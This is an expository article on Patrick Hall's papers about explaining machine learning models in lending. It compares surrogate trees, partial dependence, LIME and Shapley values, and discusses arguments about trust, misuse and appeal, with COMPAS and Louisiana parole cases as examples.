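# Patrick Hall's papers on the responsible use of machine learning explanations

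## The three papers and the ideas they rest on

Between 2018 and 2020 Patrick Hall, then at the software company H2O.ai, wrote three linked papers on explaining the predictions of machine learning models, two of them with co-authors. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. The most accurate models are often too complex for even their builders to follow, so researchers have devised many methods for describing what a model does after it is built. Hall's papers discuss the merits of these methods and the limits of what they can justify. They cover models that make predictions from tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact about that person.

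In *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018), Hall wrote for practitioners who needed to explain a model immediately. He compared several explanation methods, first on simulated data, where he knew the right answer, and then on the records of credit card customers. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), Hall, Gill and Schmidt turned to how people use and misuse such methods. Their four guidelines are to explain models for the sake of understanding, to learn how others abuse explanations, to back up surrogate models (simple imitations of a complex model) with explanations computed from the complex model itself, and to choose highly interpretable mechanisms where lives or vital operations depend on the outcome. In *A responsible machine learning workflow with focus on interpretable models, post-hoc explanation* (2020),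 Gill, Hall and colleagues put much of this advice into practice. They trained and tested models on the records of 200,000 mortgages, explained the more interpretable ones, and checked those for discrimination by race and sex.

### One applicant and one model

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. She earns $48,000 a year, her debt payments take 42 percent of her income, and her last credit card payment was two months late. Each of these facts is an *input feature*, one column in a table. The bank has the same columns for thousands of past borrowers, plus a column recording who defaulted. Training a model means searching for a rule that reproduces this last column from the others as closely as possible without merely memorising it. The bank then applies the rule to her row to estimate her probability of default, and refuses the loan if it is above a cutoff the bank has chosen.

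A *decision tree* is such a rule in the form of a flow chart. Did the last payment come two or more months late? If so, do debts take more than 40 percent of income? Every answer leads to another question or to an end point, and each end point holds a prediction. Anyone can trace the applicant's path through a small tree with a finger. A single small tree predicts rather crudely, though, and a *gradient boosting machine* (GBM) improves on it by adding up many of them:

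$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} T_b(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the applicant's row, $T_b$ is one tree and $B$ is the number of trees. The training software builds the trees one at a time, choosing each new one to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Say the sum starts at −1.4, the score of an average borrower. One tree adds 0.8 for the late payment, another adds 0.3 for the debts, and a third subtracts 0.1 for the income, bringing the score to −0.4. A standard conversion, $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a score $s$, turns the average borrower's −1.4 into a 20 percent risk of default and the applicant's −0.4 into 40 percent.

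Three trees are still readable. The GBM that Hall trained on the credit card data had 100, each up to fifteen questions deep, so the late payment can appear in many places, alongside different questions each time. A *black box* is a model whose path from inputs to prediction people cannot readily follow. The model need not be secret, since an engineer can print every question in a GBM and still not understand how it reaches its predictions. Secrecy is an additional problem when a company also withholds the model from outsiders.

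An ordinary GBM may also rate the applicant a worse risk after a small pay rise if a few past borrowers with incomes near $50,000 happened to default. A *monotonicity constraint* prevents this. When all other features are held fixed, increasing a feature with a positive constraint never lowers the prediction, and increasing one with a negative constraint never raises it. A lender predicting default would put a positive constraint on the debt ratio and a negative one on income.

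*Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017), a forerunner of the three papers, sorted models by how consistently each feature moves the prediction. In a linear model, each feature moves the prediction in one direction at a fixed rate, given by a single coefficient. In a nonlinear model with monotonicity constraints, the direction is fixed but the rate can vary. In most machine learning models, both can vary. The article classed nonlinear, monotonic models as "highly interpretable" and often suitable for regulated uses, since a lender can usually still work out which facts counted against an applicant.

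The later papers use the word "interpretable" generously. Hall's 100-tree model counts as interpretable because it had a constraint on every feature, but the constraints didn't make it any easier to read tree by tree. They guarantee the direction of each feature's effect, while its strength and its interactions with other features remain hidden in the trees. Even a constrained GBM therefore needs explaining after training.

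### Interpretable and explainable

Hall adopted a definition of *interpretable* by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human." Hall and colleagues drew on two sources for *explanation*. Sameer Singh, co-inventor of LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, defines an explanation as a "collection of visual and/or interactive artifacts" that describes a model's behaviour well enough for a user to evaluate, trust, predict or improve the model. Leilani Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation good when its audience "can no longer keep asking why".

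Singh's account treats an explanation as a tool for certain tasks, so a researcher can test one by giving it to users and seeing whether they do those tasks better. Under Gilpin's account, whether an explanation is good enough depends on who is asking. A loan officer may run out of questions well before a statistician does, and people also stop asking when a story only sounds plausible. None of the three papers includes an experiment with human readers, so whether their plots and rankings meet either standard is a matter of the authors' judgement.

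The word *interpretable* is loose too. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase is broad enough to cover a black box that somebody has explained well, and in 2018 Hall used the word in a similar way when he described methods that make GBMs and similar models "more interpretable" after training. A year later, Hall and colleagues separated the two terms. They use *explainable machine learning* mostly for *post-hoc* work, which summarises a model's behaviour after training, and *interpretable models* for models that someone has built or constrained so that people can follow them. Their list of interpretable models includes linear models, decision trees, constrained GBMs and *explainable neural networks*, which consist of small subnetworks whose curves one can plot and read. An ordinary GBM is then hard to interpret but, in their words, "not necessarily completely unexplainable".

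They treat interpretability as a matter of degree and don't always distinguish it from explanation. In one passage, for example, post-hoc explanations help to "enable" interpretability. The distinction is still useful, because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it, while a small decision tree is its own description and can only be misread.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation describes a model over a whole dataset, for example by showing that late payments weigh most across all applicants. A *local* explanation covers one prediction or a small region of similar cases, such as why this applicant's risk came out at 40 percent, and it is the kind that matters to a refused applicant. The two can differ even when both are right, because a feature that matters little on average may decide a particular case. In 2017 Hall and colleagues pointed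 out that local explanations can be more accurate than global ones, since a short stretch of a complicated curve is more likely to be straight, or at least to run in one direction.

### Why lending is the main example

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers, and requires lenders, employers and insurers to notify anyone they decide against because of such a file. SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve guidance letter on model risk, called on banks to document their models and have them independently checked.

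In an *adverse action notice*, a lender tells an applicant why it refused them credit. Each reason listed is known in the industry as a reason code, and Hall shows how lenders might get these codes from a model. For a credit card customer at the 90th percentile of predicted risk, Hall ranked the features by how much each had contributed to that prediction. The likely top three reasons for declining further credit were that the most recent payment was two months late, the fourth most recent payment was also two months late, and the third most recent payment amount was zero. The data come from Taiwan, so the list illustrates a US notice but did not have to satisfy a US regulator.

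Lenders long avoided the problem by staying with linear models, which yield reasons with almost no extra work. Hall and colleagues write that this usually meant giving up "a couple points on the accuracy scale". A GBM may recover that accuracy, but it doesn't provide reasons on its own. This makes lending a good test of whether explanation methods are ready for serious use. Lending also has good public data, because US law requires many mortgage lenders to report their loans along with the borrowers' race, ethnicity, sex and age. Gill and colleagues used mortgage records from this data, so they could test for discrimination directly.

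The legal requirements for models are less clear than Hall and colleagues sometimes suggest. They write in one place that interpretable mechanisms "are required under numerous regulatory statutes", but in a footnote that various laws "may" require interpretable models, explanations and tests for discrimination. The footnote is more accurate. A lender can be required to give reasons without being required to use a particular type of model, and it can try to extract accurate reasons from a black box after training. Whether this works is a technical question, and much of Hall's writing on explanation methods is relevant to it.

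They also make an argument that does not depend on statutes. All models make mistakes, and a person harmed by a mistake can hardly appeal without knowing how the decision was made. Their examples are mistaken refusals of a loan and of parole. For the second, they cite a New York Times account of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York who was in this position in 2016. This argument is broader than the legal one because it covers any decision that someone ought to be able to contest.

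### Publication history and the authors' interests

Hall contributed *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* to the 2018 Joint Statistical Meetings, an annual gathering of statisticians, and posted it online that October. A revised version appeared at a workshop on explainable AI at KDD 2019, a data mining conference, and Hall retitled the paper in its last online version, posted in May 2020. The later text cites Cynthia Rudin's *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which came out a month after Hall's first posting. It recommends interpretable models for critical decisions, together with explanations, debugging and tests for discrimination. Hall also announced plans to study these techniques in combination.

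The guidelines began in June 2019 as a text by Hall alone, under another title. Navdeep Gill, a colleague at H2O.ai, and Nicholas Schmidt, of the consulting firm BLDS, joined in a later version. Hall and colleagues took that version to a workshop on AI in financial services at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference. They reused the simulated formula from Hall's first paper to show how one explanation method can confirm another. The final text adds to the workshop version a warning that adversaries can manipulate LIME, as Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown in November 2019.

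The guidelines close with a diagram of a complete process for building models, and the 2020 paper continues from there. It came out that March in the peer-reviewed journal *Information*, in a special issue on machine learning with Python, according to H2O.ai's *Summary of a Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*. The journal lists Gill first, but the code repository for *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow* lists Hall first. The published paper has a note that all four authors contributed equally, and another that names Hall as "primary author". Gill built the GBMs, Kim Montgomery of H2O.ai built the neural networks, and Schmidt collected the data and ran the discrimination tests. By then Hall also had a post at George Washington University.

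The authors had a commercial stake in the subject. H2O.ai sold Driverless AI, which Hall and colleagues list among commercial packages with explanation tools, along with competing products from companies such as DataRobot and SAS. Hall and Gill had co-written a booklet on its interpretability features in 2017. BLDS advised lenders on fair lending law, which bars discrimination in credit. Both companies also had ties to Wells Fargo, the bank where a team developed the explainable neural network. The bank was a customer of H2O.ai, an investor in it, and a client of BLDS. Gill and colleagues disclosed these ties while declaring no conflict of interest, and stated that the bank had no editorial control and that the work had no external funding.

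The finding that lenders can use machine learning responsibly, given suitable software and tests, was good for both firms' business, so the comparisons behind it deserve close scrutiny. The authors made this easier by publishing code for their examples. The guidelines also include advice that would not help sales, such as the warning that explanation methods can help disguise a discriminatory model and help attackers steal private data.

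## Surrogate and direct explanations of a model

In the simulated data on which Hall tried each method in his 2018 paper, every row has twelve features, and the outcome is 1 when

$$X_1X_4+|X_8|X_9^2\geq 0.42$$

and 0 otherwise. The eight features missing from the rule are noise. Suppose $X_1$ is 0.5, $X_4$ is 0.4 and $X_8$ is −1. With $X_9$ at 0.8, the left side is 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84 and the outcome is 1. With $X_9$ at 0.3, it is only 0.29 and the outcome is 0. Hall then switched about 15 percent of the outcomes, to imitate the messiness of real records, and trained an unconstrained GBM on the result.

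A good explanation of this GBM should rank $X_9$ and $X_8$ first, then $X_4$ and $X_1$, and give the noise features almost no weight. This ranking comes from the known rule for the data, but the methods explain the GBM, which may have learned some of the noise. If a method gives weight to a noise feature, either the method or the model may be at fault.

### Surrogate decision trees

To build a surrogate tree, an analyst trains a small decision tree to reproduce the GBM's predictions instead of the true outcomes. The tree is a rough flow chart of the whole model. Features that appear often or near the top probably influence the GBM's predictions most. Where one feature sits directly below another, the two may interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. On the simulated data, the four real features were prominent in the tree, and their positions pointed to the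 interactions in the rule.

Little theory guarantees that such a tree resembles the model it imitates. Hall advises always reporting a measure of fit such as $R^2$, which here is the share of the variation in the GBM's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. He also recommends checking whether the tree is stable through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the tree on some of the rows and tests it on the rest. Even a surrogate with a high $R^2$ can be wrong about a particular person, so it is better suited to giving an overview of the model than to explaining a decision in a letter of refusal.

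### Partial dependence and ICE plots

Partial dependence plots are computed directly from the trained model. To plot the effect of a credit limit, the analyst sets every customer's limit to NT\$10,000 (New Taiwan dollars), leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this at higher limits gives a curve. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve uses the same procedure for one customer, with no averaging.

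The average effect of changing an input can differ a lot from its effect on one customer's prediction. In a notebook on his credit card model, Hall raised the credit limit from NT\$10,000 to NT\$59,500, and the average predicted risk of default fell from 27 to 24 percent. For a customer at the 80th percentile of risk, it fell from 48 to 34 percent, and for the riskiest customer it fell only from 96 to 94 percent.

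Hall recommends plotting partial dependence and ICE curves together, because ICE curves that depart from the average often indicate an interaction that the average hides. On the simulated data, the curves for $X_9$ mostly have the U shape of a squared term. They lose this shape for the rows with the highest predictions, and where $X_9$ is between about −1 and 1. In that range the squared term is small, so $X_1$ and $X_4$ can decide the outcome. The surrogate tree shows $X_9$ interacting with $X_1$ and $X_4$ in almost the same range.

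Changing one column and leaving the rest alone can produce unrealistic customers, such as one with a credit limit of NT\$950,000 and the bills of someone with a limit of NT\$10,000. The model has learned little about such cases. Hall warns that strong correlations between features can make partial dependence misleading, and suggests placing a histogram of the feature beside the plot to show which values have few training examples. But a histogram of credit limits can't show which combinations of limit and bills are rare.

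### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate around a single prediction. The software samples rows, obtains the complex model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the rows that resemble the case in question. It then looks for the simple model $h$, usually a linear one, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g,h,\pi_{\mathbf{x}})+\Omega(h).$$

The first term measures how much $h$ differs from the complex model $g$ on the rows weighted by $\pi_{\mathbf{x}}$. The second term penalises complexity and drives many coefficients to zero. A feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value, measured from the linear model's intercept.

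Hall applied LIME to three simulated rows, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the GBM's predictions. He first divided the four real features into ranges to help the linear models follow curves.

| Row | GBM's prediction | LIME's prediction | $R^2$ | LIME's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

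At the 10th percentile, LIME does well. All four real features lower the prediction, as they should for a low-scoring row, and they outweigh the noise. At the median, LIME predicts 0.47 for a row that the GBM scores at 0.30. If a lender refused applicants above a cutoff of 0.40, LIME would be explaining a refusal even though the GBM's score is below the cutoff. Hall expected a mixture of positive and negative contributions from the real features here, but they are all negative because they start from an intercept of 0.70. The noise feature $X_2$ also has a fairly large contribution.

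At the 90th percentile, LIME reproduces only 40 percent of the variation in the GBM's predictions in the surrounding region, and it assigns the largest contribution to $X_2$. Its prediction at that point is still within 0.04 of the GBM's, nearly as close as at the 10th percentile.

Hall advises users to always check LIME's fit and intercept, since its samples can include many unrealistic rows that distort the intercept. Adding interaction terms by hand may improve the fit, and cross-validation shows how much the contributions vary. A poor fit indicates that the model is strongly nonlinear near the case being explained, but Hall considers the resulting explanation "likely unacceptable."

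### Shapley values and Tree SHAP

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{P}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(P-|S|-1)!}{P!}\,\bigl[g_x(S\cup\{j\})-g_x(S)\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all $P$ features, $S$ is any subset without $j$, and $g_x(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket holds the amount that $j$ adds to $S$. The weights turn the sum into an average over every order in which the features could become known.

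Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and an average prediction of 0.20. The prediction is 0.50 when only A is known, 0.30 when only B is known, and 0.70 when both are known. A adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.10 or 0.20, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.20 and 0.70. This property is called *local accuracy*, and LIME's median row lacked it. Shapley values also have *consistency*, which means that a feature's value never falls if someone changes the model so that the feature contributes more.

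The 23 features of the credit card data form more than eight million subsets. Tree SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues developed, uses the structure of the decision trees to avoid trying each subset separately. Where a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. It works directly on the trained model, without a surrogate.

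At the 10th percentile of the simulated data, Tree SHAP and LIME both show all four real features lowering the prediction. At the median, Tree SHAP gives three of them negative contributions and $X_8$ a positive one, which is closer to what Hall expected. It also gives $X_2$ more weight than $X_1$. Since LIME's results suggested the same, Hall concludes that the GBM probably relies too much on $X_2$ in this region.

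The methods disagree at the 90th percentile, where LIME ranks $X_2$ first but Tree SHAP gives it only a small contribution. Hall suspects that $X_2$ and the predictions are linearly correlated there by chance, which a linear surrogate would pick up even though the GBM's real behaviour is more complicated. An $R^2$ of 0.40 makes this plausible, but the paper does not test it. Hall suggests plotting partial dependence and ICE for $X_2$, which would show whether the prediction changes when only $X_2$ changes.

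### Reasons for refusing a credit card customer

Hall then used the credit card data, which cover 30,000 customers. His constrained GBM reached an AUC of 0.781 on the 30 percent of customers he had held back. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The latest repayment status mattered most by average Shapley value, followed by the credit limit and the latest bill. Partial dependence showed low risk for customers who were on time or one month late, a jump at two months, and little change after that.

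A surrogate tree three questions deep had an $R^2$ of 0.86 and a typical error of 0.08. Customers in its highest-risk group were at least two months late on their latest payment and at least one month late on their fifth most recent, and their fourth most recent bill was below about NT\$17,400. The tree is a useful summary, but an error of eight percentage points could easily put a borderline customer on the wrong side of a cutoff.

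To produce reason codes, Hall ranked the features by their Tree SHAP contributions and looked up the customer's value for each. This gave three reasons for refusing the customer at the 90th percentile: two late payments and one payment of zero.

The ranking can include unsuitable reasons if the model has unsuitable inputs. This model used sex, marital status and age, which US lenders generally may not use against an applicant. In the notebook's example of the riskiest customer, the latest repayment status contributed 1.53 to the score before it was converted to a probability, age contributed 0.23 and marital status 0.17. The credit limit ranked fifth, at 0.29, but Hall calls it a questionable reason because the lender sets the limit itself with risk in mind.

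### Backing surrogates with direct explanations

This practice of backing up surrogates with direct explanations is the third of the 2019 guidelines. The first example Hall and colleagues give is the agreement between the surrogate tree and the ICE plots on the simulated data.

In their LIME example, they took real customers whose latest payment was at least two months late and fitted a linear model to a small decision tree's predictions for them. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.73 and an intercept of 0.77, which they consider logical for such risky customers. The largest coefficient for any late payment was 0.0065, so the linear model predicts about 77 percent for nearly everyone in the group. In this example, LIME describes what the customers have in common, and Shapley values can then show how one of them differs.

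For one high-risk customer, the Shapley values also gave weight to features that were not on the customer's path through the tree. This happens because the calculation includes cases where a feature near the top is unknown, so other branches also affect the result. Hall and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a slightly different tree might well use those features and the reasons would stay the same. A regulator could object that these features, although part of the model, were not used for this customer. In *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues (2021) point out that lenders must accurately describe the features they actually considered.

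Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence when both can fail in the same way. Partial dependence, LIME and some versions of Shapley values all rely on the model's predictions for unrealistic rows of data, such as rows describing people who could not exist. A direct explanation avoids the errors a surrogate makes in imitating the model, but it can still depend on those predictions.

### The dispute over Shapley values

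Hall wrote that Shapley values are the "only possible" contributions that are both locally accurate and consistent. Gill and colleagues softened this in 2020 to "only known". A theorem supports the stronger wording, but only after someone has fixed $g_x(S)$ for every subset and accepted certain axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three: players who always add the same amount receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too. If any one of these axioms is dropped, other divisions are possible. The change to "only known" doesn't address the harder question of what $g_x(S)$ should be.

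A model trained on 23 features normally needs all 23, so any unknown values must be filled in. The *conditional* approach averages over values that occur together with the known features, while the *marginal* approach draws values from the whole dataset regardless of the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

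*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which a model's output is $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, plays no part in the model but always has the same value as $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal approach assigns all 0.5 to $x_1$, while the conditional approach assigns 0.25 to each feature because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

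Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal approach because an explanation should describe how the inputs to the algorithm cause its output. The theory behind the SHAP software was conditional, but one of its main methods used marginal averages as an approximation, which Janzing and colleagues think was the right calculation. The marginal approach seems better for a refused applicant, since a feature that the model ignores is not a reason for the refusal. An auditor may prefer the conditional approach because, as Kumar and colleagues observe, it can reveal that a harmless-looking feature stands in for race.

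Other researchers also tie the choice to the purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats different reference distributions as suited to different tasks and none as correct in general. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version of Shapley values that counts a feature's indirect effects through other features, which requires some knowledge of what causes what.

Each approach has a drawback. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. A marginal calculation replaces the third value while keeping the others, so it evaluates the model on rows where the third value is no longer the product. The conditional approach avoids such rows, but its results can change when a feature is duplicated. Suppose the two-feature example gains a feature C that is an exact copy of B. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A's share rises from 0.35 to 0.367, while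 B and C receive 0.067 each. The predictions stay the same, but B's share falls by more than half, perhaps enough to remove it from a list of reasons.

As a remedy, Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2019) counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, and the permitted orders count equally, B receives the whole 0.133 and C receives nothing. The answer then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

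They also find a problem when features are independent. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the product, however different their values. The term $X_1X_4$ in Hall's rule is such a product if its features meet those conditions. With $X_1$ at 3 and $X_4$ at 0.1, the product is 0.3 and each feature would get 0.15. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but it doesn't help much in deciding which feature to change.

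Two papers from 2023 raised a more radical objection to Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that, in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. These results rule out reading a Shapley ranking as a list of the facts that settled a decision. They do not establish how often the problem arises in models like Hall's, and the second paper leaves identifying the affected functions to later work.

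In 2026 Sarpong and Commey concluded that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that authors report which version of a method they computed and what reference they used. This matters particularly for Tree SHAP because, according to Janzing and colleagues, its software switched from conditional to marginal averages, so the name alone does not identify the calculation.

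The claim in Hall's paper is therefore too broad. Shapley values are the only division of a prediction among its features that satisfies the axioms, given a stated way of handling unknown features. This is still an advantage over LIME, whose contributions need not add up to the prediction.

### Unstable explanations and correlated features

By 2021 Hall was more cautious. Hall, Cox and colleagues warn that the same consumer can receive different explanations from different models, from another configuration of the same model, or from the same model after retraining on new data. The consistency described in Hall's first paper does not prevent this, because it concerns only how a feature's share changes when its contribution grows, and two equally accurate models may rely on different features. An applicant could get different reasons in March and April for the same application, and could fairly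 question which set was true.

They suggest that lenders use constrained, stable models and test directly whether explanations remain stable. They also recommend treating a group of strongly correlated features as one feature. In the example with the duplicate, B and C then receive 0.15 together, and A returns to 0.35. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the pair receives the full 0.5 under both approaches, so the dispute over unknown features no longer arises within the group.

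Grouping loses some detail. The credit card data contain six monthly repayment records, which are probably correlated. A lender that grouped them would merge Hall's first two reasons into something like "late payments in the past six months". That may be easier for the customer to understand, but US rules call for the specific features behind a refusal. A customer who wants to dispute an error in the records also needs to know which month to check.

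## Explanation, understanding and trust

A refused applicant who receives accurate reasons knows how the model reached its prediction, but not whether the lender should be using that model. Hall, Gill and Schmidt addressed this question in their four 2019 guidelines, which cover the purpose of explanations, their misuse, how to check surrogate models and which models to use for high-stakes decisions.

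### Understanding a model without trusting it

In *Guidelines for Responsible and Human-Centered Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (June 2019), Hall first advised using explanations "to enable understanding, not trust". Hall and colleagues later softened the wording by dropping "not trust", but kept the idea. In their view, explanations increase understanding, while trust should come from testing for discrimination and from debugging, which means checking a model for errors and weaknesses.

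Their first example is an unconstrained GBM that they trained on the Taiwanese credit card data. Shapley values, averaged over customers, showed how heavily it relied on the latest repayment status. They then plotted the model's residuals, or prediction errors, against that feature. For a predicted risk $p$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the residual they used is

$$r=\operatorname{sign}(y-p)\sqrt{-2\,[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]}$$

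A customer who defaults despite a predicted risk of 10 percent has a residual of 2.15, and one who pays despite a predicted risk of 70 percent has a residual of −1.55. In the plot, many customers who defaulted after being at most one month late had large positive residuals, and many who paid after being more than one month late had large negative ones. Hall and colleagues conclude that the model gives lateness too much weight and is explainable "but probably not trustworthy".

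The residuals are weaker evidence than they seem that the model gives repayment status too much weight. Suppose 70 of every 100 customers who are two months late go on to default, and the model gives each of them a 70 percent risk. Its predictions for the group are right on average, yet the 30 who pay all have residuals of −1.55. Any model that makes good use of a strong predictor will make its worst errors on the people for whom that predictor is misleading. Showing that the weight is excessive would require comparing predicted and actual default rates at each repayment status, or finding a model that relies less on this feature and predicts better. Hall and colleagues report neither. A lender might still dislike depending so much on one feature, since a mistake in its recorded value could change a customer's prediction drastically.

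Their second example is of trust without explanation. Banks used neural networks to detect fraud years before reliable explanation methods were available, and trusted them because they performed well. The sources for this are a 1998 patent and publicity about the software company SAS. They are better evidence that banks used the networks than that the banks were right to trust them. Trust based on performance is also easier to justify for fraud than for lending, because a bank usually learns soon whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent but never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

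Hall and colleagues grant that explanations "typically increase trust in models as a side-effect" when users find them acceptable. This complicates the guideline, because *trust* can mean how confident people feel or how much confidence the model deserves. A plausible explanation can make people more confident without making the model more deserving of that confidence. But explanations can also be evidence of how much confidence the model deserves, as in the credit example, where the Shapley values indicated which feature to plot the residuals against. In June 2019 Hall had written that explanations are likely necessary for trust in many cases but never sufficient in all of them. That describes both examples better than a separation between understanding and trust does.

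### Misuse and outside scrutiny

The second guideline asks practitioners to study how explanations can do harm. Research has shown that explanations can make a discriminatory model look fair. They can also expose private data, because attackers who see explanations alongside predictions can more easily work out facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person. Explanations may also help people copy a model through its public interface. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use explanation methods to audit their own systems for these weaknesses.

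Lenders must give refused applicants reasons for the decision, so they can't avoid the risk by keeping every explanation to themselves. But they can limit what they reveal. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that an adverse action notice need not state how or why a feature counted against the applicant. The notice therefore reveals less than a full table of Shapley values.

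Outsiders can also use explanation methods constructively, to examine models whose owners keep them secret. The example in the guidelines is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk that someone will offend again. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica alleged that the score was biased against Black defendants. The company behind the score replied that it predicted accurately regardless of race, as Humerick (2020) recounts in *Reprogramming Fairness*. Hall and colleagues note that ProPublica's analysis has drawn criticism, and they take no position on its quality. They cite it only as evidence that "motivated activists can crack" a proprietary model using surrogates and similar methods.

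Even that limited claim is open to doubt. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term in a linear model may reflect effects of age and criminal history that the model's other terms miss. If Rudin is right, ProPublica approximated the score without finding out how COMPAS calculates it.

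The third guideline would call for a direct explanation as a check, but outsiders often can't produce one. Partial dependence plots, for example, require running the model on altered inputs, which someone with only a list of past scores can't do. That person can still measure whether scores and errors differ between racial groups without using a surrogate model.

### The argument from appeal

The fourth guideline became narrower between versions. In June 2019 Hall called for "fully transparent" mechanisms in all systems that affect humans. The final text calls for highly interpretable ones in "mission- or life-critical" uses. Hall and colleagues consider this prudent because black boxes are hard to explain, can behave surprisingly, and may be biased or insecure. Their other argument, about mistaken refusals of loans and parole, is only a few sentences long, and one can reconstruct it as follows:

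1. Every model will sometimes be wrong.
2. People should be able to appeal against wrong decisions that seriously affect them.
3. To appeal, they need to know how the model reached its decision.
4. Explanations of a black box provide this knowledge only approximately.
5. Grave decisions therefore call for interpretable models.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a moral claim, and the authors came to stress it more. In the 2020 workflow paper, Gill and colleagues wrote that the opportunity to appeal "may deserve the most attention" of the processes transparency supports. They wanted people to be able to both appeal and override a model's decisions, and described this as a failsafe for those affected, whether or not the law requires it.

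The third premise rests on the case of Glenn Rodríguez, described in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Rodríguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but New York's parole board denied him parole in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score. He discovered that one of the inputs was wrong. Because the company that made COMPAS treated the weights as proprietary, he could not show how much the error mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and successfully argued for parole in spite of it. He left prison in May.

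However, his problem was secrecy, and an interpretable model can also be secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. According to The New York Review of Books, several courts have upheld this secrecy even when defendants wanted to challenge the score's design. Fordham Law News (2023) reported that the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the New York board for relying on a version of COMPAS that the public could not examine.

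Rodríguez could also have learned the effect of the error without an interpretable model, if someone with access to COMPAS had entered the correct answer and compared the two scores. The comparison would have been exact however complicated the model was, so the fourth premise does not hold for this kind of appeal. Interpretability matters more when a person accepts the data but objects to the rule, for instance because it counts something that should be irrelevant. Even then, seeing the rule is only a first step, because according to the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Explainability*, an explanation covers how a model used its inputs, not why the model is right.

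A case from Louisiana suggests that the third premise leaves something out. ProPublica reported that, under a law that took effect in August 2024, prisoners may appear before the parole board only if a scoring system called TIGER rates them as low risk. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with a clean disciplinary record that year, lost his parole hearing because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Prisoners can't change most of the factors it uses, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and none reflects what they have done to reform.

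Knowing these factors would not help Alexander much, because the board can no longer set the score aside. It still could in 2021, when Alonzo Allen appeared before it with the same rating and a similar criminal history. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The prison's warden described how hard Allen had worked to overcome his addictions, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Allen won by presenting evidence that was not included in the score. Some appeals require knowing the reasons for a score and others only benefit from it, but every appeal needs someone with the authority to overrule the model.

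### Replacing black boxes or explaining them

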